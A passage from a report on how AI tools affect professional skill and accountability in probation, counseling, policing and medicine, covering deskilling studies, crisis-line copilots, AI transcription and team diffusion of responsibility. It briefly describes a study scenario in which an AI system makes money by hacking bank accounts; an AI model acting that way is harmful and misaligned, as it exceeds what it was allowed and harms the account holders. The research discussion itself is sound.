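Workload is the most obvious rival explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, so the centers could take more patients off their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the period before the software and 1,382 after. Doctors examining nearly twice as many patients may look less carefully at each one, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

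Chance may also have inflated the starting detection rates. The two centers with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as happens when an ordinary quarter follows an unusually good one. The result also depends heavily on the five women among the doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. Based on these figures, the women account for about two thirds of the fall in detections. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

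Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a general drift over time because such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it also makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to spot an adenoma. They may have looked less hard. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI support, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected such support. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination as before, so they were probably overlooking smaller growths.

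### The Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial better suited to finding a lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

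| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' figure rose to 36.3 percent, but they were seeing older patients by then, and the increase disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

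This doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a final detection rate from about 23 to 31 percent, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one is still possible. The Norwegian measure also ignores the smallest polyps, which may be the ones that the Polish doctors overlooked. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. If so, the loss of skill isn't permanent, but it could still matter in a clinic that uses the software nearly every day and has to work without it when it breaks down.

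The trainees' results bear on never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to persist after the software was removed, but it didn't. The trainees performed better while the software was running and apparently learned nothing from it. However, they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it can't show what happens to someone who has the software from the first day. Three of the seven trainees also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

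The evidence on deskilling in medicine is thin as well as mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence on clinicians' unaided skill after they had used AI and found only the Polish study.

### From the bowel to the interview

The 6-point figure should not be applied to probation or counseling. Spotting a polyp is a visual search that lasts a few minutes. Asking Daniel about suicide means judging when to press him, tolerating a silence and deciding whether to believe his answer. An alert that tells the counselor to ask leaves all of this to her, so it may take away less practice than software that draws a box around a polyp. A copilot that writes the question for her takes away more practice than the alert does.

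The likely mechanism carries over better than the number does. Someone who expects a tool to catch things may look less carefully, even when the tool is off. An officer used to receiving summaries may listen less closely in a meeting that nobody records.

A decline would also be harder to notice in criminal justice and behavioral health. Researchers can look up Polish doctors' detection rate, but a probation service has no equivalent figure for how often an officer picks up a hint of relapse, and a counselor who misses suicidal thoughts may never find out.

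Even if the tool is nearly always available, staff need the skill to catch its mistakes. They also need it when they change jobs. A counselor who has only ever worked with a text copilot may move to a phone line, where there is no draft to edit.

### The crisis-line copilot in India

That worry comes from a counselor on a WhatsApp crisis line in India. In March 2025, the service introduced a copilot that counselors can ask for a draft reply during a chat, which they can then send, edit or discard. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, surveyed 56 counselors, interviewed 20, watched eight at work and analyzed messages from 108.

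In the survey, 98.2 percent of counselors rated the copilot helpful, and 78.6 percent said it reduced their stress. Most (69.6 percent) agreed that it had improved their counseling, while 7.1 percent disagreed. But 55 percent of the interviewees worried that their skills would deteriorate. One said that relying on the copilot too much would leave them without the skills they needed after a move to phone calls. Another avoided it because they wanted to learn the work first.

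These findings are compatible, since a counselor can feel more capable now and still worry about the future. They also come from different groups. The survey covered people who had used the copilot for at least a month, so it missed anyone who had tried it and given up. The researchers deliberately chose interviewees with a wide range of habits, including people who hardly used it.

Neither figure shows whether the counselors became more skilled. A counselor who sends warmer and better-organized messages with a copilot may reasonably feel she has improved, even if she couldn't write them alone. Only a comparison of counselors' unaided messages before and after they used the copilot could show this, and the researchers did not make one. Counselors with less than six months' experience reported the most improvement, an average of 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.57 among those with more than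 three years. The newer counselors may have learned more, but they also have the least idea of how good their unaided replies would have been.

Pham and colleagues began with 94,209 messages that counselors sent while using the copilot and kept the 27,778 in which the counselor had substantially edited the draft. The excluded 70.5 percent include both messages for which the counselor rejected the draft and messages almost identical to the draft, so that figure is not an acceptance rate. The researchers counted a message as almost identical if it scored above 0.9 on a standard measure of word overlap, on which 1 means the same text.

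Counselors get full practice at composing replies when they reject a draft and write their own, but almost none when they send the draft untouched. The published figures don't separate these cases, so the share of drafts sent nearly unchanged could be anywhere between almost zero and 70 percent. A helpline that wants to know whether its counselors are still composing replies should count rejected and untouched drafts separately.

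Counselors showed some judgment in their edits. They deleted a question in just over half of the edited messages and removed an expression of empathy in about a third. Some counselors told the researchers that the copilot moved to coping strategies too early. Recognizing that a question is premature is a counseling skill, but it is easier than thinking of the right question while someone in distress is waiting.

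### Is writing the note part of thinking?

The same question arises with software that writes up meetings, which is far more common in probation and social work than copilots are. Suppose Daniel mentions in one supervision meeting that he sleeps badly, that his sister may lose her lease and that he missed a clinic appointment. An officer who writes the note has to decide whether these are connected. If software writes it, the summary may list them accurately under "health," "accommodation" and "attendance," and the officer can approve it without making that decision.

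Social work teachers tend to see learning to write as part of learning to analyze critically. An Open University (2026) course on professional writing, for example, treats the two as one core part of a social worker's development. Pham and colleagues note a similar debate in medicine, where educators warn trainees against relying on AI notes before they have learned to write their own.

There is also a good case for AI note-taking. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68 percent of their time on text-based work, including emails and data entry. Few would claim that all of it is reflection. In *AI note-taking*, an article for a professional magazine, the social worker Ken-Akparanta describes paperwork as draining and credits AI notes with transforming her practice. A tired officer who writes up five meetings from memory in the evening may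 think less about Daniel than one who reads an accurate summary the same afternoon.

The most detailed look at AI transcription tools in social work comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that the social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and that many felt they had regained time for the work they had trained to do. Oliver Bruff, another Institute researcher, said in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there.

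The study has little evidence on skills because the councils had hardly examined them and had mostly counted hours saved. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organization, the Institute found almost no systematic evidence on how transcription affects professional skills.

The interviews show that social workers use the same product in quite different ways, and these probably differ in how much thinking they leave to the worker.

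| How the worker uses the tool | What the worker still has to do |
|---|---|
| Dictates or types notes after the meeting, and the tool turns them into a record | Remember what mattered, choose it and put it into words |
| Records the meeting, then writes the report from the transcript | Choose what mattered and put it into words |
| Records the meeting and approves the tool's summary | Notice what is wrong or missing |

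Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway council in Scotland, told the same webinar that he thinks of the tool as a Dictaphone and a typist. The comparison fits the top row fairly well, because a social worker dictating to a typist still composed the note aloud. It fits the bottom row badly, because a typist did not decide what the note should contain.

Approving a summary properly can be demanding work. Some social workers checked line by line and saved no time, while others took two minutes. One worker found that the tool had recorded signs of suicidal thinking that nobody had discussed in the meeting. Bruff described a wider shift from writing records to judging records that AI has written, and said that nobody yet understands what it means for the profession.

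Probation officers are in much the same position. In *Scribe and Prejudice*, a short notice for the Probation Institute, Rowley sees "many resonances with probation" in the Institute's report. In *AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*, Scottish Legal News cites a National Audit Office estimate that Justice Transcribe could save 450,000 staff hours a year. That is less than an hour a week for each of the roughly 12,000 officers it had reached by September. If writing does help officers think, the loss per officer may be modest. A service could protect the most valuable writing with little extra work if officers let the tool write up routine meetings and wrote their own account whenever a person's risk or circumstances had changed.

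### Practice with simulated clients

Language models can also provide the practice that other tools take away. A trainee can talk to a simulated client at any hour, make mistakes without hurting anybody and try again. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in a randomized study of 94 novice counselors in the United States and Britain (*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*).

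Each novice had a ten-minute text chat with one simulated client, a 20-minute practice chat with a second and a final ten-minute chat with a third. The practice client was the kind of person a treatment court sees, a veteran with a history of substance misuse who was attending therapy under a court order and trying to regain contact with his children.

Half of the novices only practiced. The other half could also open feedback on each reply after sending it. The feedback pointed out strengths, explained what the reply should have aimed for and suggested another wording. Software then scored the first and last chats. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of replies that showed each behavior. An asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

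| Behavior | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6* | +5.4 |
| Good reflections (giving back what the client conveyed) | +1.4 | +3.7* |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6* |
| Poorly judged suggestions (a fall is good) | −5.9* | −5.5 |

Novices who only practiced with simulated clients became less empathic, probably because the clients' responses acted as feedback. The researchers had instructed the clients to resist advice, and novices with and without other guidance learned to give bad advice less often. But the clients did not respond any differently to warmth, and the novices without other guidance offered less of it. Louie and colleagues add that the last client was also less forthcoming about her feelings, which led novices to ask more questions and show less sympathy.

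The two groups differed significantly only in empathy, by 15 points, and nearly two thirds of that gap came from the decline in the group without feedback. The feedback group did improve in reflections and questions, but its gains were not clearly different from the other group's smaller ones. The study therefore gives strong evidence that feedback prevented a decline in empathy and weaker evidence that it improved reflections and questions.

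During the session, the novices who practiced alone lost empathy, but their confidence in their listening skills rose by about a third of a point on an eight-point scale. They went from underrating themselves to overrating themselves. This is a reason to be careful with the Indian survey, where counselors also reported feeling better at their work.

The study has limits that matter to an agency considering such a system. It lasted 75 minutes, and the final test was another simulated client, so nobody knows whether the gains would last or carry over to real clients. None of the scenarios involved suicide. No group trained without AI, although the gains in questions and reflections were about as large as those in an earlier study of role-play with human supervisors. The researchers trained the scoring software largely on the same expert comments they had used to train the feedback model, so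 the novices may partly have learned to write the kinds of responses those experts favored.

Several participants found the feedback's constant emphasis on validating feelings unrealistic, and one with experience of addiction work said that the right response to the veteran was concern for his children and a call to child protection. Another, who received corrections on six of seven replies, was afraid of becoming an "off the shelf counselor." The feedback came from a small model that is now several generations old, and a current one would probably contradict itself less. Whichever model they use, supervisors have to decide whether all trainees should learn one style.

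### Feedback after the decision

The practice system and the Indian copilot can produce similar sentences, but the copilot offers a reply before the counselor has thought of one, while the practice system waits until she has committed to her own. Louie and colleagues cite earlier studies in which suggestions during a conversation distracted learners and sometimes left them worse off when the help stopped. Their own design has this problem too, since some participants said they felt less secure in the last chat, when the feedback was gone.

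A crisis line could use the same model in both ways. In ordinary chats, counselors would write their own replies and the software would comment afterward. Pham and colleagues suggest milder versions, such as limiting the number of drafts per conversation or offering a single sentence of empathy instead of a full message.

Risk assessment is harder to learn because natural feedback is scarce. If a counselor assesses 200 people a year and 2 percent of them later attempt suicide, there will be four attempts, too few to show whether her judgment is improving, and she may not hear about all of them. Choudhury and colleagues' pilot study suggests that being told the right answer after every case isn't enough on its own. A supervisor who listens to a recording and says "he mentioned the lease twice and you didn't follow it up" gives the counselor something to change next time.

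Existing transcription software could help officers keep up their listening skills. Daniel's probation officer could write a short note from memory before opening the transcript. If the note left out Daniel's remark that he has stopped taking his buprenorphine, the officer would find out within minutes. Doing this for one meeting in ten would take little time and would give the officer regular feedback on listening, which most officers stop getting once they qualify. This proposal follows from the counselor study and would need its own trial.

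### Working without the tool

Frequent unassisted work was not enough to keep up doctors' performance at the Polish centers. After the software arrived, they still performed 47 percent of their examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. The centers had, in effect, done what many professionals first think of to prevent deskilling, which is to set aside some days without the tool.

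One possible reason is that the unassisted days gave doctors practice but little feedback. A doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't learn about it. A counselor who worked without prompts on Fridays would have the same problem if no one told her which questions she forgot.

A better version would run the software out of sight and show its output afterward. The doctor would finish the examination and then see which spots the software had marked. The counselor would finish the session, record her view, and then read the questions the software would have suggested. This would combine unaided work with quick feedback, though neither colonoscopy study tested it.

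Clients can be worse off when staff go without a useful tool. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work at the same helpline in which counselors with a copilot did better on 23 measures of counseling quality. The loss is greatest with trainees, who gain most from the help, as the Norwegian figures suggest. But trainees also have the most to lose from never working unaided. With simulated clients, a trainee can handle the first fifty crises alone without putting a caller at risk. Experienced staff could work unaided on lower-risk real cases, with a colleague or the hidden software checking afterward, and use simulations to practice for rare emergencies.

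## How responsibility shifts within a team

Practice and feedback protect each person's skill, but a mistake can pass through everyone on Daniel's team even when they are all good at the job.

### Six people and one order

Suppose Daniel's low risk score arrives on a Tuesday morning with a recommendation of monthly reporting. An hour later, his sister phones the probation officer to say that he has been losing sleep and has given away his tools. The officer records the call in the contact log. That afternoon, the coordinator's software summarizes the week's records on one page, and the team meets on Wednesday.

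| Team member | What they know | What they do in the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The digest, with the score at the top and a line near the bottom reading "sister concerned about sleep" | Speaks first and reads out the digest |
| Probation officer | The score and the whole phone call | Agrees to monthly reporting and expects the counselor to raise anything clinical |
| Counselor | The suicide attempt, and what giving away possessions can mean | Hears only about poor sleep and assumes the score covers his history |
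| Defense attorney | A relapse that Daniel mentioned in confidence | Cannot reveal it, and welcomes fewer demands on a client |
| Prosecutor | The score and the criminal record | Has no objection |
| Judge | That nobody objects | Signs the order |

Together, these people know enough to see the danger. But the digest leaves out the tools, and the officer doesn't realize that they matter more than the lost sleep. The counselor would realize it at once, but no one tells her about them. By the time she can speak, two colleagues have treated the case as routine, and the team has other people to discuss. The judge takes her silence for agreement. If Daniel attempts suicide that month, each of the six can truthfully say that someone else was in a better position to speak up.

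*Healthcare Professionals' perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health* (Auf, Nygren and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 Swedish psychologists, nurses, welfare officers and social workers about AI tools they might use. A nurse said that patients sometimes hint at suicide without naming it, and that a system reading only their text could miss the hint. Participants also asked who would be accountable if an AI recommendation harmed a patient. Because the interviews were about possible tools, the answers reflect expectations rather than experience.

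### Diffusion of responsibility

*Diffusion of responsibility* means that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. Psychologists adopted the term in the 1960s to explain why witnesses to an emergency are often less likely to help when they believe others are watching too.

It can make six reviewers less reliable than one. Suppose an officer who knows that nobody else will look at a digest checks it against the file 80 percent of the time. Now suppose six people receive the digest, and each counts on the others and checks it only 20 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them checks is

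1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

or 74 percent. These rates are invented, and the calculation is generous because it assumes that the six check independently. If a busy week stops one of them from checking, it probably stops the others too.

Responsibility also spreads to people who do not work directly on a case. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues list developers, data providers, policymakers and frontline users, and warn that it may then be unclear who is responsible for a harm. In Daniel's case, analysts fitted the formula, an official decided which scores should lead to monthly reporting, and a manager bought the digest software, but none of them has met him.

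People do not necessarily hold an AI tool or its developer more responsible when the tool takes over more of the decision. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible responses. An AI system left some participants all six options and cut the choice to four, two or one for the others. Participants who had a single option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than did participants who had all six. So if a restrictive tool makes staff feel less responsible, they may not see anyone else as more responsible instead.

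The evidence on real care teams is thin. Most experiments on AI advice test one person at a time, and Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams*, describe a lack of empirical data on using AI to improve teamwork. Their best evidence is about individual clinicians, who made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with an AI consultation tool across 39,849 primary care visits in Nairobi. Their closest example of team research is a pilot with 221 nursing students in 56 teams. A system recorded who spoke and where people stood during simulations, then used the data to help the students review their work. Students and teachers rated it useful, but the students were not using AI advice to make decisions.

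The best field study of a group using a risk score is still the one from Douglas County, Colorado, where child welfare caseworkers mostly explained away a new tool's scores. But everyone in that group did similar work. A treatment court team that is led by a judge and has used a score for five years might behave quite differently.

### Defensive agreement

Diffusion of responsibility makes people stay silent, but team members may also agree with a score to protect themselves. This *defensive agreement* happens when departing from a score is riskier for their careers than following it. Kentucky's bail judges seem to have done this when they followed recommendations that gave them no new information.

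A simple model shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose an officer who departs from a score and gets a bad result takes all the blame, while an officer who follows the score takes only a share, *s*. Let *f* be the chance of a bad result if the officer follows the score and *d* the chance if the officer departs from it. An officer who cares only about blame will depart only when

*d* < *s* × *f*

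Suppose Daniel's score is high and the tool recommends weekly reporting. The officer thinks weekly appointments will make Daniel lose his job, and so puts the chance of a new offense at 20 percent with weekly reporting and 15 percent with monthly reporting. On these estimates, monthly reporting is better for Daniel and for the public. But if following the tool would shift three quarters of the blame for a new offense onto the score, the officer's expected blame is 0.25 × 20, or 5 points, for following it and 15 points for departing from it. The officer would face less expected blame for departing only if monthly reporting cut the chance of a new offense below 5 percent.

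The incentive is weaker in the other direction, because an agency rarely disciplines an officer for seeing someone too often. That may be one reason Georgia's parole officers overrode scores upward more often than downward. An officer who overrides a low score, like the one in the Wednesday meeting, mostly loses time, because they have to find weekly appointments and explain the decision.

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues raise the career risk as a concern but do not measure it. They add that challenging a score may take technical knowledge that probation staff lack, which puts an officer at a disadvantage in an argument with managers. It remains uncertain how many probation officers agree with a score to protect themselves.

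### The moral crumple zone

An officer who follows a score to avoid blame may end up taking more of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined how the press and investigators explained accidents involving automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator in a *moral crumple zone* protects the system by absorbing the blame for it, despite having had limited control over it.

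Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and stuck open, so cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and operators wrongly concluded from another reading that there was too much water. They therefore turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

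Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but concluded that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but argues that others had shaped them, including the designers of the control room and the managers who had put up with the faulty pipe for weeks.

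Daniel's counselor is in a similar position. She had the training to recognize the danger, but the digest showed her the wrong reading. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a hospital example in which a chatbot recommends a medicine the patient should not take, and the nurse "in the loop" gets the blame for missing it.

Experiments offer some support. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments that asked 1,801 people to imagine a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake. One member was a human, and the other was either another human or an AI. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100.

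| Mistake, and whose responsibility participants rated | Human teammate | AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, own responsibility (first experiment) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Serious lending failure, another person's | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| Filing error, another person's | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Irresponsible lending, own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discrimination, another person's (fourth experiment) | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discrimination, own (fourth experiment) | 45.3 | 55.6 |

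Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when judging themselves. The researchers attribute this to perceived autonomy, since participants saw the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to choose. The mistakes were imagined and set in a bank, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. But the uncertainty about who caused the mistake resembles that in a real inquiry into a case like Daniel's.

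In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), by contrast, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts, and they blamed the AI more than the user. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites two driving studies with conflicting results. In one, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had erred, and in the other they blamed automated drivers more. The results probably depend on who performs the harmful act. The AI hacked the accounts itself, whereas a risk score has no effect until a person acts on it, so people would likely blame the probation officer or judge who used the score.

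Some people who are blamed deserve it. In *R v Gibson*, decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales in September 2026, a police officer had given Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the sentencing judge recognized the resulting statement as rhetoric and relied only on a few facts that the victim had really described. The Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable," and the officer is under investigation. This officer chose the tool, wrote the instruction and knew the purpose, whereas Daniel's officer did not choose the software and had no way of knowing what the digest would leave out.

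### How work and risk move between agencies

Responsibility can also move from one agency to the next. In Hertfordshire, England, police tested software that transcribed video interviews with victims of domestic abuse and drafted their witness statements. An officer checked each draft before the victim signed it. According to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, the trial reduced the administrative burden on the officers who took statements but increased it for disclosure officers and prosecutors.

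The original evaluation, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), supports only the second half of that claim. It reports that officers spent more time on each incident when they used the software.

| Type of call | Extra time on the call | Extra time on paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Led to an investigation | 6 minutes | 48 minutes |
| No crime recorded | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |

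Across all incidents, the average was about 18.5 extra minutes, or between 43 and 67 minutes a shift. Yet most of the officers who had used the software said it sped up their statements. It produced a draft in two or three minutes, and that saving was easier to see than the time spent correcting the draft. Officers who found writing hard, including one with dyslexia, seem to have gained the most. The evaluation relied on monthly averages supplied by the police and covered an early version of the software, so a later version could well save time.

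The extra work for other people came from disclosure, the prosecution's duty to show the defense relevant material. For each AI-assisted statement, the officer in the case had to report at least three more documents to prosecutors, then redact and supply them on request. Some interviewees also described a second check of the statements, outside the official process, before the case went to prosecutors.

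Using AI to draft victims' statements shifted risk as well as work. For one incident, the evaluators compared the AI's statement with an officer's. The officer wrote that the man had knocked the phone out of the victim's hand, while the AI wrote that he had taken it and disconnected the call. In another draft, the software invented a "known history of violence." Officers also worried that the software used words a witness had not said, such as "insidious." If an officer misses such an error, the victim signs the statement and may have to explain in court why her account has changed, although she has the least control over the software.

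Probation staff work with information that other agencies have already handled. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that a recent review of the criminal courts recommends AI summaries of police and prosecution case files, and that these summaries could limit what a probation officer sees when preparing a pre-sentence report. The officer might carefully check Justice Transcribe's account of the interview but rely on a summary of the offense that left out something important two agencies earlier.

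Police have already passed on false information from AI. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* describes how West Midlands Police used Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on visiting football fans. Its output mentioned disorder at an earlier match that never took place. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that several forces began using commercial AI tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them, and that Alex Murray, who heads the Police.AI centre, stepped in to stop some of them.

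The same court review recommends that each agency buy or build its own AI tools, but McClory-Tiarks and colleagues advise caution. If a tool saves an agency's own staff ten minutes per case but adds fifteen minutes to prosecutors' work, an agency that counts only its own hours will consider the tool a success.

### What real accountability requires

It is fair to hold people responsible for a decision only if they could have known what was wrong and could have done something about it. *Don't blame me* calls these the epistemic and causal conditions of moral responsibility. In a care team, they amount to six practical requirements.

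| Requirement | What it means for Daniel's probation officer |
|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Can keep him on weekly reporting without asking permission |
| Access to the underlying facts | Can open the contact log and see which answers produced the score |
| Time | Has the minutes to read them before the meeting |
| Competence | Knows that the score does not estimate suicide risk, and whom to ask about it |
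| A duty to give reasons | Has to explain the choice, whether or not it matches the score |
| Protection for dissent | Faces no penalty if a reasonable override turns out badly |

If one of the six requirements is missing, meeting the other five may not be enough. The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to turn off the pumps, but they lacked access to a crucial fact, that a relief valve was stuck open. Similarly, an officer who can see every record but has 15 minutes for 20 cases doesn't have enough time to use the records.

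Staff need experience in the job, so that they can notice what a tool has left out, and experience with the tool itself. The Hertfordshire interviewees agreed that only experienced officers should use the statement software, and one set the minimum at two years' service. But officers on the video team usually stayed only three to six months, which limited how well they could learn the software's particular faults.

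To protect dissent, an agency has to change the division of blame in the model above, where an officer takes all the blame for a bad result after overriding the score but only a quarter after following it. The agency can narrow that gap by judging an override on what the officer knew at the time, and by reviewing failed decisions that followed the score as closely as those that did not.

Support for these requirements comes more from accident histories and moral argument than from experiments that add one requirement at a time and count the errors. The requirements still help identify when a signature is only nominal oversight, meaning human review that exists on paper but rarely detects or corrects errors. The judge in the Wednesday meeting, for example, had full authority to refuse but almost no access to the facts.

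### A named decider and separate first opinions

A team can counter diffusion of responsibility by naming one person for each decision before the meeting. In Daniel's case, the judge decides how often he reports, the counselor decides whether he needs an urgent suicide assessment, and the officer passes on anything new from the family. In England, detained patients already have a named decision-maker, the responsible clinician. The team should also name the manager who approved the digest software, because Hsu and colleagues warn that AI can shift authority from clinicians to developers and organizational leaders.

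The evidence for this design is indirect, and some of it points to a risk. People readily hold a human responsible for a mistake made alongside an AI, so a named decider will attract blame whether or not they could have acted. Naming a decider without supplying the six requirements therefore creates a moral crumple zone.

Separate first opinions address the loss of knowledge as information passes between people. Before anyone sees the digest or the score, each discipline writes a sentence or two on what has changed and what it recommends. The officer would write, "Sister phoned Tuesday. Not sleeping, has given away his tools," and the counselor would read this note before the meeting. The coordinator would read out the opinions first and the score last.

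Experiments on people working alone have found mixed results from recording a view before seeing the software's advice. In a team, this also stops the first speaker from setting everyone else's answer. Crime fell more at treatment courts where clinicians attended both meetings and hearings, which is weak evidence for hearing from every discipline.

One drawback of this design, easy to foresee from Hertfordshire's experience, is that written opinions are records that other people may request. A counselor's first opinion could reach the prosecutor, so she should write only what she would say aloud in the meeting. Daniel's attorney should be exempt from writing one, since even a blank space could hint that there is something to hide.

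### A challenger, written reasons and smaller caseloads

A rotating challenger is a team member assigned for the week to argue against whatever the score recommends. This makes dissent easier, because a challenger who questions a low score is doing an assigned task rather than picking a fight with a colleague. Rotating the job keeps any one person from becoming known as difficult. But the prosecutor and the defense attorney would sometimes have to argue against the side they usually take, which may not be proper for a lawyer with a client, so a team could leave the lawyers out of the rotation.

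This idea rests mainly on that argument about incentives. In the nearest trial, the critic was software, and physicians' scores rose more often than they fell after they read its criticism. A human challenger may do better or worse. If the role fails, it will probably be because the challenger raises the same mild doubt about every case and the team moves on. Limiting the role to decisions that reduce contact with someone, such as Daniel's move to monthly reporting, would keep it rare enough for the team to take seriously.

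Many agencies require written reasons only when staff override a score, which makes agreeing easier than overriding. Requiring a sentence for every decision removes that difference. In Georgia, where officers' decisions matched the score 74 percent of the time, this would have meant nearly four times as many written reasons as requiring them only for overrides. Each reason would need to mention a fact about the person, because "agree with score" adds nothing. Officers would also need to write the reasons themselves for the requirement to be of much use, since software can now produce a plausible sentence of agreement in a second.

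Caseload limits give officers time, and none of the other designs work without it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird warn of "work intensification," in which managers expect officers to produce AI-drafted reports quickly and take on more cases. Suppose a service credits a transcription tool with saving ten minutes per meeting, and an officer needs three of those minutes to check the summary. If managers fill all ten minutes with new cases, the officer will have to stop checking summaries. An agency should therefore base its caseload limit on how long proper checking takes, which it can measure.

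Research on time pressure is mixed and only partly supports the idea that smaller caseloads lead to more careful review. A smaller caseload gives staff time for careful review, but an agency would still have to test whether they use it that way.

### AI around the report

Forensic psychiatry has the most developed division of labor between professional and tool. A forensic psychiatrist writes reports that advise a court, for example on whether mental illness contributed to an offense. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, proposes that AI should help prepare the report but not write it. Software may transcribe interviews, index documents, build a chronology and summarize records, since the psychiatrist can check this work against the file. The psychiatrist alone judges credibility, weighs conflicting evidence and forms the opinion, because a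 court can cross-examine a person about their reasons.

Under Hudon's additional working rules, the institution writes down which tasks the software may do and tests it on old or simulated files before using it on a live case. Every entry in a chronology links to the page it came from. The psychiatrist checks each important statement and writes the reasoning personally. A log records the product, its version, the instructions and what the psychiatrist accepted or rejected, and the report describes for the court how AI contributed.

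No trial in forensic psychiatry supports the whole model, and Hudon says direct evidence there is limited. The strongest support comes from general medicine, where language models tend to leave things out more often than they make things up. In one study of hospital discharge summaries, GPT-4 Turbo invented fewer details than physicians (0.23 per summary against 0.31) but omitted about twice as many (1.75 against 0.86). In a 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewers found invented details in 2 of 100 summaries and omissions in 25. Newer models may do better on both, though omissions are still harder to spot than inventions in fluent text.

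Human experts are biased too. Hudon cites a review of 24 studies that identified ten kinds of bias in forensic psychiatry, so an opinion written without AI is not necessarily sound. But Hudon argues that an expert can explain and defend how they reached a conclusion, whereas nobody can question a language model about why it passed over a document.

The omission figures also weaken Hudon's distinction, because choosing what goes into a chronology requires judging what matters. Suppose Daniel faces a new charge and a psychiatrist has 900 pages to read. The software builds a chronology but leaves out a hospital letter about his suicide attempt. The psychiatrist can use the links to confirm every entry, but no link leads to the missing letter. She would have to search the file herself for self-harm, medication and earlier diagnoses, and read some of it in full, which would use up part of the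 time the software had saved.

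## What the law counts as a human decision

Under Hudon's rules, a forensic psychiatrist must write and defend every opinion in person. Most laws require much less. Some require only an authorized person's signature, others require a stated reason, and a few require an agency to show that someone really considered the case.

At the end of Daniel's Wednesday meeting, a judge signed an order for monthly reporting that nobody had opposed or properly examined. Whether the law counts that as a human decision depends partly on the jurisdiction.

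### Wisconsin: a score may inform a sentence

The leading American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk tools.

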